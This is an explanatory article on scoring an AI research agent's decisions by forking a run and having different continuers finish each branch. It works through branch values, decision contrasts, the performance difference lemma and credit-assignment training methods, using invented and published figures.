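# Who should carry on from the fork? Choosing the continuation policy when scoring an AI agent's research decisions

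## What is scored when a research decision is tested by running its branches to the end?

An AI research agent is a program that carries out research tasks with little human help. In machine learning, it reads a codebase, proposes a change, runs the experiment, looks at the results and decides what to try next, sometimes over several days. The agent consists of a language model, which does the reading and writing, and a surrounding program called the harness, which determines what the model sees, which tools it can call and when the work continues.

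Much of a long research run depends on a few choices, such as which hypothesis to test, whether to trust a surprising number, and when to drop a direction. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such choices into 24 types, from judging whether the evidence suffices to deciding whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon a line of work. Anyone who builds or oversees research agents has reason to judge these choices separately from how well the agent writes code.

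One way to grade an agent's choice is to go back to the moment when the agent made it, copy the project once for each option, have someone finish the work on every copy, and compare the results. The grade then depends partly on who finishes the work, since an option that succeeds with a strong engineer may end in a crash with a weaker one.

A decision point, or fork, is a moment in a research run when the agent has more than one option. The prefix is everything that happened before the fork, including files, results and conversation history. A branch is the prefix plus one of the options.

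### An example: tune the schedule or write the kernel

In a hypothetical case, an agent has to train a small language model to the lowest possible loss under a fixed compute budget. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The agent has a working training script and a few baseline results, and it has noticed that one operation, attention, takes up much of the training time. It has two ideas but only enough budget to pursue one properly.

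The safe option is to sweep learning-rate schedules, which means training with several schedules and keeping the best. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and a schedule varies it during training. The agent only has to edit a few numbers and start the runs, so almost nothing can go wrong, but the gain will probably be modest.

The ambitious option is to write a custom attention kernel. Attention is the operation by which the model relates each word to the words before it, and a kernel is the low-level program that performs an operation on the graphics processor. A faster kernel would let the model train on more text within the same budget, but a subtle error in the kernel can spoil the training without producing an error message. An agent that fails at this has used up its budget without improving on the baseline.

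*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a real task much like this one, Karpathy's autoresearch benchmark. An agent receives a single training file for a model of roughly 50 million parameters and has to lower the model's validation loss, with 300 seconds for each training run. It can change, among other things, the learning-rate schedule, the attention pattern and the model's shape. A run that crashes, times out or runs out of memory counts as a failed experiment. Such work also routinely involves choosing between cautious and risky ideas. *AutoSOTA* (2026), for example, describes a research system that starts with a library of at least ten ideas, each with a risk level, and mixes low-risk parameter tuning with riskier structural changes.

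### Why one finished run does not settle the matter

Suppose the agent writes the kernel and the final loss is disappointing. The kernel may have been a bad idea for this model, or it may have been a good idea that the agent implemented badly. The run may also have gone worse than most runs like it would have. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) points out that a run's outcome depends on the quality of the execution and the environment as well as on the judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) likewise objects that benchmarks that score a whole project mix research taste with skill at implementation.

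A good result doesn't show that the decisions behind it were good, either. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* that an agent that answers questions by searching documents can reach the right answer after redundant searches or with half the evidence missing.

Chance plays a large part in a run's final score. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave six pairings of agent and model the same machine-learning task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each pairing 52 times with the data, prompt and budget fixed, and scored the programs by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Within the median pairing, scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of all six pairings lay within 0.0095 of one another. Two runs of the same pairing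 therefore typically differed by more than the pairings' averages did. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) studied 60,000 runs on coding problems and found that repeated runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text, and that these small differences grow into different solution strategies.

Some methods grade decisions without running anything further. Zeng and colleagues, for example, write explicit rules that fix the right answer to each case in advance. The grades are only as reliable as those rules. In a check on 60 cases from an earlier version of their benchmark, an independent model that answered blind agreed with the rules in 15. It is unclear whether the model or the rules were wrong in the other 45.

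Pan and colleagues search old records for forks that occurred naturally. About a third of their forks come from pairs of attempts at the same task that share an equivalent beginning and then diverge. The rest come from single runs in which the agent tried one direction, saw it fail and then completed the task by another. Only 502 of 4,657 candidate forks passed the filters. Researchers also can't choose which agent finished a recorded branch. In 13 of the 124 pairs of software-engineering attempts, one branch came from GPT-5.5 and the other from GPT-5.4, so the agent that finished the work differed along with the decision. An experimenter who creates forks deliberately can choose the decision, the options and the agent that finishes each branch.

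### The forking procedure

With the schedule and the kernel as the two options, the experiment runs as follows.

1. Save the state at the decision point: the files, the running processes, the results so far, the remaining budget and the conversation that the agent has seen.
2. Restore that state once for each option and force the option. In one copy the next move is the sweep and in the other it is the kernel, whatever the agent would have preferred.
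3. Let a continuer work on from there until the run ends. One completed run of a branch, from the decision point to a scored result, is a rollout.
4. Score the final result of each rollout by the same measure, here the loss of the trained model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and average the scores for each option.
6. Subtract one average from the other.

*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to tool use, where an agent completes office-like tasks by calling software functions. Yuan and colleagues have a model work through a task once, then pick decision points along that run. At each point they keep the original decision, sample alternatives from the same model, and restore the same state before trying each candidate. The same model then finishes each branch under greedy decoding, meaning it always writes the most probable next piece of text, and a program checks whether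 the task's requirements hold at the end. Each candidate gets one rollout, scored pass or fail, so there is nothing to average. They kept the pairs in which one candidate passed and the other failed. Training the model on 1,150 such pairs raised its scores on three tool-use benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.4 points, which suggests that even these crude comparisons contain some information about the decisions.

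Restoring the state requires more than copying a folder, because the environment must return to exactly what it was, including things the agent never saw, such as a tool's internal counters. The agent must see only the history it had at that moment, or knowledge of the first branch would leak into the second. For agents that repair software, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, require that any fixed series of actions lead to the same distribution of results from the restored copy as from the original. They included a task only if it behaved consistently over three reruns.

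Software can now do the saving and copying quickly. *Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records every model call, tool call and file change in a history like that of the version-control program Git. It can start a copy of the agent, with its files and processes, from any point in that history. Such a fork took 134 to 143 milliseconds in environments ranging from 42 megabytes to 5.8 gigabytes. That is about 2 to 3% of the time an agent needs for a single turn, and about a fifth of the time that Docker, the usual software for packaging such environments, needs to save one. The system cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email, and can only log them.

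Finishing the branches takes the most compute. Li and colleagues used 321 hours on H100 graphics processors to train a coding agent with replayed branches, compared with 188 hours for the ordinary method with the same number of original runs. Research branches will often need more, since each may involve training models.

### Branch value and decision contrast

Write h for the prefix, a for the option, Y for the final score and μ (the Greek letter mu) for the continuation policy: whoever or whatever makes the choices after the decision point. The branch value is

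Q(h, a; μ) = E[Y | h, do(a), μ].

This is the expected final score after prefix h, option a and continuation by μ. E is the average over all the rollouts that could follow, which an experimenter estimates by averaging over the rollouts actually made. The term do(a) means that the experimenter has option a carried out, whether or not the agent would have chosen it. If the experimenter instead compared old runs that tried a kernel with old runs that tuned a schedule, the two groups would also differ in whatever led the agent to each choice, perhaps a slow attention routine in one and a badly set learning rate in the other. Forcing both options from the same prefix removes that difference.

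Meng and colleagues define the same quantity for their document-searching agents. In reinforcement learning it is called the action-value function and usually written Q^π, where π is the policy of the agent being trained, which also makes all the later choices. Using a separate symbol for the continuation policy allows a different agent to make those choices.

The decision contrast between options a and b is the value of one branch minus the value of the other under the same continuation policy:

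D(h; a, b; μ) = Q(h, a; μ) − Q(h, b; μ).

If the score is the reduction in loss, so that higher is better, a positive contrast favours option a. The contrast only compares the options, so it is near zero whether both are excellent or both are hopeless. It also applies to only one prefix, because the same kernel may be a worse choice once half the budget is gone. Meng and colleagues instead subtract the average value of alternatives drawn from a pool of feasible actions, so their figure depends on the pool, unlike a contrast between two named options.

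They also tested whether replayed branches recover the true value of each action, using a small artificial environment where a computer can calculate that value by enumerating every possible future. Over 2,000 saved decision points, a trained predictor had a root-mean-square error of 0.116. Correcting its predictions with replays of a selected subset cut the error to 0.067. In real research the true values aren't available for comparison, and the practical limit is the number of rollouts. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that separating the agents in their flight-delay task would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

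### What belongs to the continuation policy

μ covers everything that produces the later choices, including the model, the harness, the tools, the sampling settings, the compute budget and the stopping rule.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that these details can greatly affect scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each next word. In the same harness, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. For another model, Devstral-2, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0 made no significant difference, but at temperature 0.2 it solved 63.5% of the problems in one harness and 34.9% in another. These are scores for whole coding tasks, not branch values, but they show why it isn't enough to record only "continued by Devstral-2" when the choice of harness can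 change the score by nearly 30 percentage points.

Budgets and stopping rules vary just as widely. Li and colleagues cap their software agent at 50 actions. Jaffe and Sherburn end a research run after 40 hours of computing on one H100 or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. In the invented example, a tight limit would hurt the kernel far more than the sweep. A continuer that has to stop early may have only a first version of the kernel, which compiles but returns wrong numbers, while the sweep will already have produced a usable schedule. Part of the contrast would then be due to the stopping rule, and a reader could not tell this from the contrast alone.

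### Who could carry on

Changing who finishes the branches can reverse the sign of the contrast, even when the prefix and the options stay the same. In self-continuation, the agent that made the decision also finishes every branch. In reference continuation, a different agent, usually a stronger one, finishes them. Best-of-n continuation makes n rollouts from each branch and counts only the best result. In human continuation, people finish the branches. With a fixed executor, each decision-maker under test keeps choosing what to do next, but one agent implements the experiments for all of them, which holds coding skill constant. In TasteVal, for instance, the model under test only describes experiments and interprets their results, and the same coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code for every model and every human expert.

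## Why can changing who carries on reverse the verdict?

Suppose that a rollout in the kernel-or-sweep example scores 1 if the final loss beats the baseline by a fixed margin, and 0 otherwise. The branch value is then the chance of success. That chance is the product of two others: the chance that the continuer implements the option correctly, and the chance that a correct implementation pays off. With invented figures for both:

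| Who carries on | Sweep | Kernel | Kernel minus sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 | 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 | −0.42 |
| A stronger reference agent | 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60 | 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 | +0.075 |

The verdict (the sign of the decision contrast) favours the sweep when the agent carries on and the kernel when the reference agent carries on. The quality of the ideas is the same in both rows, since a working kernel helps 75% of the time whoever wrote it.

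If nothing else changed, the agent's own verdict would flip once it implemented more than 0.57 / 0.75 = 0.76 of kernels correctly. But an agent that improved this much would probably also stop making occasional mistakes in sweeps, which would raise its sweep value to 0.60 and the threshold to 0.80.

A continuer that is better at everything need not reverse the verdict, which depends on the ratio of the sweep's implementation rate to the kernel's. The kernel wins when this ratio is below 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25. The ratio is 4.75 for the agent and 1.11 for the reference agent. A third continuer that completed half as many sweeps and half as many kernels as the reference agent would also have a ratio of 1.11, so the kernel would win again. The verdict flips in the table because the reference agent completes kernels 4.5 times as often as the agent but sweeps only slightly more often.

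Handing the work to the reference agent raises the sweep's value by 0.03 and the kernel's by 0.525. These gains are the two branches' execution gaps. The contrast therefore shifts by 0.495 in the kernel's favor, which is more than the sweep's lead of 0.42.

The two verdicts also take very different numbers of rollouts to establish. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, an experimenter needs roughly 17 rollouts of each branch when the agent carries on and roughly 640 when the reference agent does, by the usual sample-size formula for comparing two proportions. With 20 rollouts per branch, the sweep would come out ahead by chance about a quarter of the time when the reference agent carries on.

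### Adding up the later steps

The two continuers in the table differ only in their implementation rate, but a real continuation consists of dozens or hundreds of choices. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves the performance difference lemma, which divides the difference in performance between two continuers among those choices.

Write π for the agent whose decision is under test and μ for another continuer. Let V(h; π) be the expected final score if π carries on from prefix h. The advantage of a step a′ at a prefix h′ is

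A(h′, a′; π) = Q(h′, a′; π) − V(h′; π).

This is what π gains or loses if a′ happens once and π then does the rest. For a branch with H steps left after the option, the lemma becomes

Q(h, a; μ) − Q(h, a; π) = E[A(h₁, a₁; π) + … + A(h_H, a_H; π)],

where h₁ is the prefix just after option a, and the average is over the rollouts that μ produces. So the difference between the two continuers is the expected sum of the advantages of μ's steps, each valued as if π took over immediately afterwards.

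Kakade and Langford state the lemma for tasks that go on forever and in which later rewards count for less. The proof is short for a research run, which ends and gets one final score. Before each step of one of μ's rollouts, we can write down the score to expect if π took over at that moment. The first figure averages to Q(h, a; π), because the option has already happened and π would do everything else. After the last step, nothing is left for π to do, so the final figure is the actual score, which averages to Q(h, a; μ). The change from the first figure to the last is the sum of the changes at each step, and the average change at each step is the advantage of what μ did there.

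The invented figures are consistent with this. We can treat writing the kernel as one choice between correct and faulty code. When the agent carries on, the kernel branch is worth 0.15. Correct code raises that to 0.75, an advantage of 0.60, and faulty code lowers it to 0, an advantage of −0.15. The reference agent writes correct code 90% of the time, so its expected advantage is 0.90 × 0.60 − 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.525. The reference agent always succeeds on the sweep branch, so its expected advantage there is 0.60 − 0.57 = 0.03.

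The lemma averages over prefixes that μ reaches, but π may rarely reach them. The agent in the example gets a working kernel in one rollout out of five, so its rollouts contain little information about the choices that come after a working kernel, such as how to use the time saved. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch: an agent's choices can be close to the best available at the prefixes it usually visits while large improvements remain at prefixes that an optimal agent would visit. An experimenter who has only the agent's own rollouts usually can't infer the reference agent's verdict from them.

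In an extreme case, an agent moves along a chain of positions where two of the three available moves lead away from the goal. If the chain has length 50 and the agent moves at random, it needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal from the far end. With any realistic limit on steps, it scores practically zero after every first move, so self-continuation would show no difference between a move towards the goal and a move away from it.

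### When a verdict is safe

The lemma also gives a condition, based on total variation distance, under which two continuers must agree. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one continuer's distribution over next steps into the other's. If it is 0.05, an experimenter could pair the continuers' random draws so that they take the same step 95% of the time.

Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, H steps remain after the option, and the distance is at most ε at every prefix.

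1. The advantages of π's own steps average to zero. The expected advantage of μ's step at a prefix h′ is therefore the sum, over all possible steps a′, of [μ(a′ | h′) − π(a′ | h′)] × Q(h′, a′; π). Kakade and Langford use the same rewriting to estimate how much a changed policy would gain.
2. At most a share ε of the probability differs, and moving it from one step to another changes the expected score by at most ε, because scores span only the range from 0 to 1.
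3. Over H steps, these differences add up to at most Hε for one branch.
4. A contrast involves two branches, and one may rise while the other falls. The contrast therefore changes by at most 2Hε.

If a contrast is larger than 2Hε under one continuer, it has the same sign under the other. This guarantee is less useful at realistic numbers of steps. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) built a benchmark from failed runs of agents doing simulated back-office work for an online shop, and those runs average 66 steps. The table gives the contrast needed for a safe verdict.

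| Steps remaining | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 66 | 0.13 | 1.32 | 6.60 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 6.00 | 30.00 |

A contrast between scores from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing where an entry is 1 or more. The agent's lead of 0.42 for the sweep would be safe over 300 steps only if the other continuer stayed within 0.0007 of the agent at every step.

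Some of this weakness comes from the sum in step 3, which counts a new divergence at every step even though two continuers that have already diverged can't diverge again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) avoids this double counting in a related problem, where one agent works in two slightly different environments, by tracking how much the two distributions still overlap. If we apply the same argument to two continuers, the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − ε)^t, so 1 − (1 − ε)^H can replace Hε.

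The improvement is modest: at ε = 0.01, the guarantee lasts for 68 steps instead of 49. It can't be extended much further without more assumptions, because Lobel and Parr's worst case also applies here. If a continuer behaves exactly like a flawless agent except that it makes an irreparable mistake at 1% of steps, only about 5% of its rollouts are free of such mistakes after 300 steps.

Another way to refine the limit is to add up the distances between the two continuers at the prefixes that the work actually passes through. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for how far a training update may safely move a language model. If two continuers behave identically except at one step, where their distance is 0.2, the limit for one branch would be 0.2 instead of 0.2H.

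Counting every token, a word or piece of a word, as a step makes the problem worse. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate the classical limit on the error in predicting how a training update will change a model's score. For a 4,096-token response, the limit is 1,677, even though the score can't exceed 1 and the old and new models differ by at most about 0.7% of probability at each token. Their own tightest limit is 8.2, which is still too large to guarantee anything.

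Actual agents are much further apart than any column of the table assumes. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, forked runs of a coding agent at 30% and 70% of their length and let either the same model or a different one finish them. The two models were versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 14 billion parameters, both at temperature 0. At the early forks, 74 to 77% of the swapped continuations differed from the original run at the very first command, compared with 6 to 35% when the same model carried on. With a distance anywhere near 0.75, the bound is useless after one step. (The comparison counts exact command strings, so two commands that do the same thing in different words count as different.)

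Still, a bound that guarantees nothing doesn't show that verdicts reverse often. It allows for every difference losing the whole score, but many differences, such as the order in which two agents open the same files, don't affect the score. Swapping the model in Gonuguntla's runs changed 61 to 94% of the later commands, but it changed whether the problem got solved in only five of 358 cases, compared with none of the 359 same-model controls. This is weak reassurance, because the models solved at most 3% of the problems in the original runs, so there was little success to gain or lose. Each fork also had only one option, so these runs show that a branch's outcome can change with the continuer, but they don't show how often a contrast between options changes sign.

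H falls as a run proceeds, so the same contrast is safer at a late fork than at an early one. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that training should allow smaller changes early in a text, because they affect everything that comes after. In Gonuguntla's runs, swaps 70% of the way through altered fewer of the remaining commands than swaps at 30%. This is inconvenient for research, where an agent often picks its direction near the start.

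### The walk along the cliff

Readers can check one such reversal by counting moves in a standard textbook example from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An agent walks across a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from a start square in the bottom left corner to a goal in the bottom right (R Documentation, *Cliff_walking*). The squares between the start and the goal are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every move. If it steps into the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start.

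Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods on this grid, Q-learning and Sarsa. In both, the agent keeps an estimate of how many points it will collect after each possible move from each square. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but on one move in ten it picks a direction at random to explore. After each move, it adjusts that move's estimate towards the reward it just received plus the estimated value of the next move. Q-learning uses the best available next move for this, while Sarsa uses the one the agent actually makes, which may be random.

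The decision point is the square directly above the start. The agent can turn right and walk along the edge of the cliff, or go up another row first. With perfect play from then on, the edge route takes 12 moves and the detour takes 14, so their values are −12 and −14, and the edge route is better by 2 points.

If an agent moves at random one time in ten, about one move in forty is an accidental step down. Such a slip ends in the cliff from any of ten squares along the edge, so the agent has roughly a 22% chance of falling before it gets across. The edge route saves two moves, but a fall loses 100 points and sends the agent back to the start. On the detour, one slip down usually does no harm, because the agent lands on the edge row and can climb back. The detour is clearly better for this agent.

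Each method learns values that fit its assumptions. Q-learning finds the path along the edge, while Sarsa finds a longer, safer path through the upper part of the grid. During training, the Q-learning agent collects fewer points than the Sarsa agent because it walks along the edge while still making random moves, and sometimes falls off. Sutton and Barto note that if the agent gradually stopped exploring, both methods would settle on the edge path.

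Q-learning's estimates are like scores from a flawless reference continuation, and Sarsa's are like scores from self-continuation. Both are correct, but an agent can do worse by acting on values calculated for a better agent than by acting on values calculated for itself. In the research example, if the agent writes the kernel because the reference agent would succeed with it, but then has to finish the job itself, its chance of success falls from 0.57 to 0.15.

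The comparison is limited because a programmer can switch off the walker's random exploration, and it will then cross safely along the edge. There is no similar way to remove an agent's inability to write kernels.

### Everything that follows counts

Changing the continuer is one of several ways to intervene in a recorded run. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents software for finding the step that made an agent fail. Shah treats the run as a structural causal model, a set of variables in which each one comes from earlier ones by some mechanism. The language model is the mechanism that produces the actions, and the tools produce the observations. The software offers five interventions at a chosen step:

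- draw the action again from the same model;
- force a particular action;
- replace the result that a tool returned;
- edit the history that the model sees;
- swap the model from that step onward.

The forking procedure forces an action, and changing the continuation policy amounts to swapping the model for every step after that action. In both cases, the agent makes all later decisions afresh.

Shah's main finding is that the simplest intervention, drawing a step again, can make a harmless step appear as responsible for a failure as the step that caused it. Suppose a run of three steps failed because of the second, where the model goes wrong 30% of the time, and the other two steps make no difference. If an experimenter draws the first step again, the agent also has to redo the second, so the failure rate drops from the observed 100% to 30%. Drawing the second step again gives the same result,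 because the experiment measures the total effect of redoing a step and everything that follows it.

Shah identifies the cause as the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero. Redrawing the third step leaves the failure rate at 100%, so the rule picks the second. The rule also found the right step in a three-step model with a planted cause. For failures that need two separate errors, Shah instead averages each step's contribution over different combinations of fixed and redrawn steps. In one test, this method gave the two steps that caused the failure 0.44 and 0.45, and a step that played no part about zero. All of these tests used small artificial models, and none swapped the language model partway through.

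A branch value is a total effect of the same kind. The kernel's 0.15 includes all the debugging the agent will do and its later decision about when to give up. Subtracting the other branch's value removes only what the continuer would do equally well on both. Meng and colleagues finish both of their branches with a frozen copy of the agent, so they treat a decision's credit as relative to that copy. They also link the random draws in the two branches, which reduces the noise without changing the average. Shah considers such linking hard once the two conversations have diverged, and leaves it to future work to separate a step's direct effect from its later consequences.

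Canale and Soulis control for the part of the effect that comes merely from starting again. They have one model diagnose another agent's failed run by proposing one replacement action at one step. The original agent, which they call the worker, then carries on five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action at that step. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The control matters because when they replayed the worker's own action at a randomly chosen step of a failed run, the worker went on to succeed 27.7% of the time.

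Even with this control, the value of a repair depends on who has to use it. In one run, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries, and the worker's email was missing or incomplete. Seven of the thirteen diagnosing models replaced the email at step 43, and the worker then completed the task in all five attempts. Two others inserted an instruction at step 34 to look up an order, and the worker then succeeded in three of five attempts.

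The same pattern may explain an odd result for GPT-6.1 Sol. Its repairs raised the worker's success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it saw the whole failed run, but by only 30.6 when it had to intervene while watching the run unfold. In the live setting, 81% of its interventions in failing runs made the worker read something, compared with 41 to 48% for the other four supervisors, and it stepped in earliest on average. Canale and Soulis point out that an early read leaves the later decision to the worker, which may repeat the mistake. A more capable worker might make better use of the information, and the early repairs would then score higher. Canale and Soulis used only small models as workers, so they could not test this.

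## What does the score measure when the agent carries on from its own decision?

Under self-continuation, a branch's score estimates what the option is worth to the agent given its current coding skill, debugging habits and tendency to give up too early. In the running example, the sweep is worth 0.57 to the agent and the kernel 0.15. If the agent must finish the work alone, these are the right figures for choosing between the two, even if a better engineer would do well with the kernel.

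Self-continuation also avoids a handover. Another continuer would have to pick up half-finished code and notes that it did not write, and any trouble it had with them would affect the score. Self-continuation is useful for training too, because contrasts measured with it show how to change the agent to raise its expected score.

### From replayed branches to a training signal

Meng and colleagues train their document-searching agents with PCCC-RL (PCCC stands for prefix-conditioned counterfactual credit). The agent, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, answers questions that require facts from several passages. It can search for passages, read one in full, check whether a text supports a claim, or finish by giving an answer and a list of supporting passages. The final score is 1 if both the answer and the list are exactly right, and 0 otherwise.

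A round of training goes as follows.

1. Freeze a copy of the agent and let it attempt 64 questions eight times each. Save the state of the tools before every action.
2. Let a small neural network, trained on earlier rounds, predict each action's credit: how much better the action is than the alternatives.
3. Pick some of the actions at random for checking. An action is more likely to be picked if its prediction is uncertain, if it would affect the training update strongly, or if it is cheap to check.
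4. For each picked action, draw an alternative from the prefix alone, without looking at what the agent did or how the run ended.
5. Restore the saved state twice. Carry out the original action in one copy and the alternative in the other, and let the frozen agent finish both.
6. Subtract one final score from the other and use the difference to correct the prediction.
7. Update the agent once, then freeze the new version for the next round.

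Meng and colleagues audited 39,936 restorations like those in step 5 and found no mismatch in the saved fields or in what the agent saw next.

The correction in step 6 makes up for the actions that nobody checked. If the predicted credit is d, the chance of a check is q and the observed difference is D, a checked action receives d + (D − d)/q and an unchecked one keeps d. For example, if d is 0.1, q is 0.05 and the check gives a difference of 1, the action receives a credit of 18.1. Over many such actions, 95% would keep 0.1 and 5% would get 18.1, which averages to the correct value of 1. The correction also adds noise. In one analysis of 16,000 decisions, the top 1% carried about 26% of the total weight in the update.

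After training, the agent gave a correct answer with complete evidence on 56.71% of questions in HotpotQA and 36.82% in MuSiQue, two standard collections of multi-step questions. These scores were 4.19 and 3.86 percentage points above those of a baseline with the same access to replays. The baseline fitted a scoring model to the observed differences and used its output without correction. Most of the gain came from having fewer answers that lacked a supporting passage.

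The advantage appears only after many rounds. After a single update from the same starting point and the same replays, PCCC-RL led the other method by only 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, and neither lead was statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiments also don't compare continuation policies, because the agent finished its own branches in every method that used replays. They show that self-continuation can support useful training, but not that it works better than continuation by another agent.

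### Why the gradient calls for the agent's own continuation

Training follows the gradient, the direction of change in the agent's parameters that raises its expected final score fastest. Write J for that expected score, ψ_t for the change in parameters that makes the agent's action at step t more probable, and Δ_t for the corrected credit of that action. Theorem 2 of Meng and colleagues is

E[ψ₁Δ₁ + ψ₂Δ₂ + …] = ∇J,

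provided that the continuer is the version of the agent that produced the original runs. The argument has three steps.

1. The probability of a run is a product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and those of the tools' responses. Only the actions depend on the agent's parameters, so the gradient is the average of the final score times the sum of all the ψ_t.
2. The agent made all the later choices in its own runs. Given a prefix and an action, the average final score is therefore the branch value under self-continuation, and that value can stand in for the score.
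3. Subtracting a reference value that depends only on the prefix has no effect on average. The probabilities of all possible actions sum to 1, so making one action more probable makes others less probable by the same total amount.

Step 2 is the one that fails if a different agent finishes the branches. In the running example, let p be the agent's probability of choosing the kernel. Its expected score is 0.15p + 0.57(1 − p), which has a slope of −0.42 in p, the same as the contrast under self-continuation. Training with the reference agent's contrast of +0.075 would raise p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the agent's expected score from 0.36 to 0.318, at least until the agent got better at writing kernels.

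The alternative must come from the prefix alone, for the reason given in Step 3. Suppose one of two actions scores 0 and the other scores 1, and the reference value is always the score of the action just taken. Every credit is then zero, so the agent learns nothing even though each comparison is accurate. When Meng and colleagues let the reference depend on the chosen action, the MuSiQue score fell by 1.50 points.

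The theorem holds only for the version of the agent that produced the runs. Each update makes the frozen copy slightly out of date. Credit is relative to that copy, so it can change with every update, though by no more than the limit from the previous section.

Meng and colleagues found that one ordinary update changed the credit by 0.0099 on average over 1,200 prefixes. The measured divergence between the two versions implies an average total variation distance of at most about 0.04. If the distance were 0.04 at every prefix, the limit on the change with 15 actions left would be 2 × (1 − 0.96¹⁵), or about 0.9, roughly 90 times the actual change. When the same frozen copy was used for eight updates of double size, the average change rose to 0.071, and the credit for one decision in twenty changed by more than 0.23. Credit for searches changed most, since a different search changes which evidence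 the agent can find later.

Across twelve combinations of update size and refresh interval, the final MuSiQue score stayed between 36.0% and 37.3%, with no consistent trend, so it seems acceptable in this task to let a slightly outdated copy of the agent carry on. But successive versions of one model are much more alike than two different models, so these figures don't show what would happen if a different agent carried on.

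### Other versions of self-continuation

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to teams of language-model agents that solve mathematics problems. In the simplest team, a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor writes the solution. The paper's method, C3, draws several alternative messages from the same role at the same prefix and has a frozen copy of the team finish the run from each one several times. Each message's credit is its average score minus the average of the others. Restoring the prefix is simple in these teams because each agent reads only recorded text.

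Four continuations per message were enough to rank the messages in the two-agent team. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from 16 fresh continuations, close to the 0.73 between two independent rankings from 16 continuations each. The correlation for a trained predictor was only 0.29. Training with C3 brought the team to 82.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same credit.

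More steps after the decision can make the options much harder to rank. Chen and colleagues split each message's continuations in half and ranked the messages separately by each half. For the opening message, the two rankings correlated at 0.64 in the two-agent team and 0.01 in a chain of ten agents. The noise roughly doubled in the longer chain, but the correlation fell mainly because the variance of the messages' true values dropped from 0.077 to 0.003. The first agent in the long chain was a Reader, and it made little difference which of its messages the team used. An early research decision could matter far more, but an experimenter would need to check this before running many rollouts from it.

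In Davinci-Tool, the tool-use method of Yuan and colleagues, the agent samples its alternative decisions but finishes every branch under greedy decoding, so the continuation policy differs from the one that made the decisions. In the running example, the agent writes a correct kernel in 20% of its ordinary attempts. Under greedy decoding, it would write nearly the same kernel every time, so the branch would be worth 0.75 if that kernel is correct and 0 if it isn't, instead of 0.15.

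This matters less to Yuan and colleagues than it would to Meng and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues train with direct preference optimization, which makes the better of two decisions more probable relative to the worse one. It needs only the order of the two decisions, not the size of the difference. But the order can also be wrong if the greedy attempt happens to fail on an option that the agent usually completes. After training, the agent improved by 8.0 points on tasks where the user had left out necessary information but got worse by 1.5 points on tasks where a needed function was missing.

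### How weak execution changes the contrast

With π as the agent and μ as the reference agent, the execution gap of option a is

G(a) = Q(h, a; μ) − Q(h, a; π).

The agent's own value for option a is therefore Q(h, a; μ) − G(a), and likewise for option b. Subtracting one from the other gives

D(h; a, b; π) = D(h; a, b; μ) − [G(a) − G(b)].

The contrast under self-continuation equals the reference contrast minus the difference between the two execution gaps. For the kernel and the sweep, this is 0.075 − (0.525 − 0.03) = −0.42. If the agent fell short of the reference agent by the same amount on both branches, the gaps would cancel and the contrast would stay the same. The contrast reverses sign when the favoured option's gap exceeds the other option's gap by more than the reference contrast.

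The gap between the agent's results and the reference agent's can differ between two options even when the agent is equally skilled at both. Suppose the agent must choose between two kernels that are equally hard to write. The agent gets either one right 20% of the time and the reference agent 90% of the time. But a working version of the first kernel helps in 75% of cases, and a working version of the second helps in 25%.

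| Who carries on | First kernel | Second kernel | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The reference agent | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.45 |

The gaps are 0.525 and 0.175, because a failed implementation loses more when the idea is good. The ranking stays the same, since the agent is held back by the same factor on both kernels, but the contrast is less than a quarter as large. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting it would take roughly 140 rollouts per branch when the agent carries on, and about 15 when the reference agent does. So even where self-continuation gives the right order, weak execution can greatly increase the number of rollouts needed to establish it.

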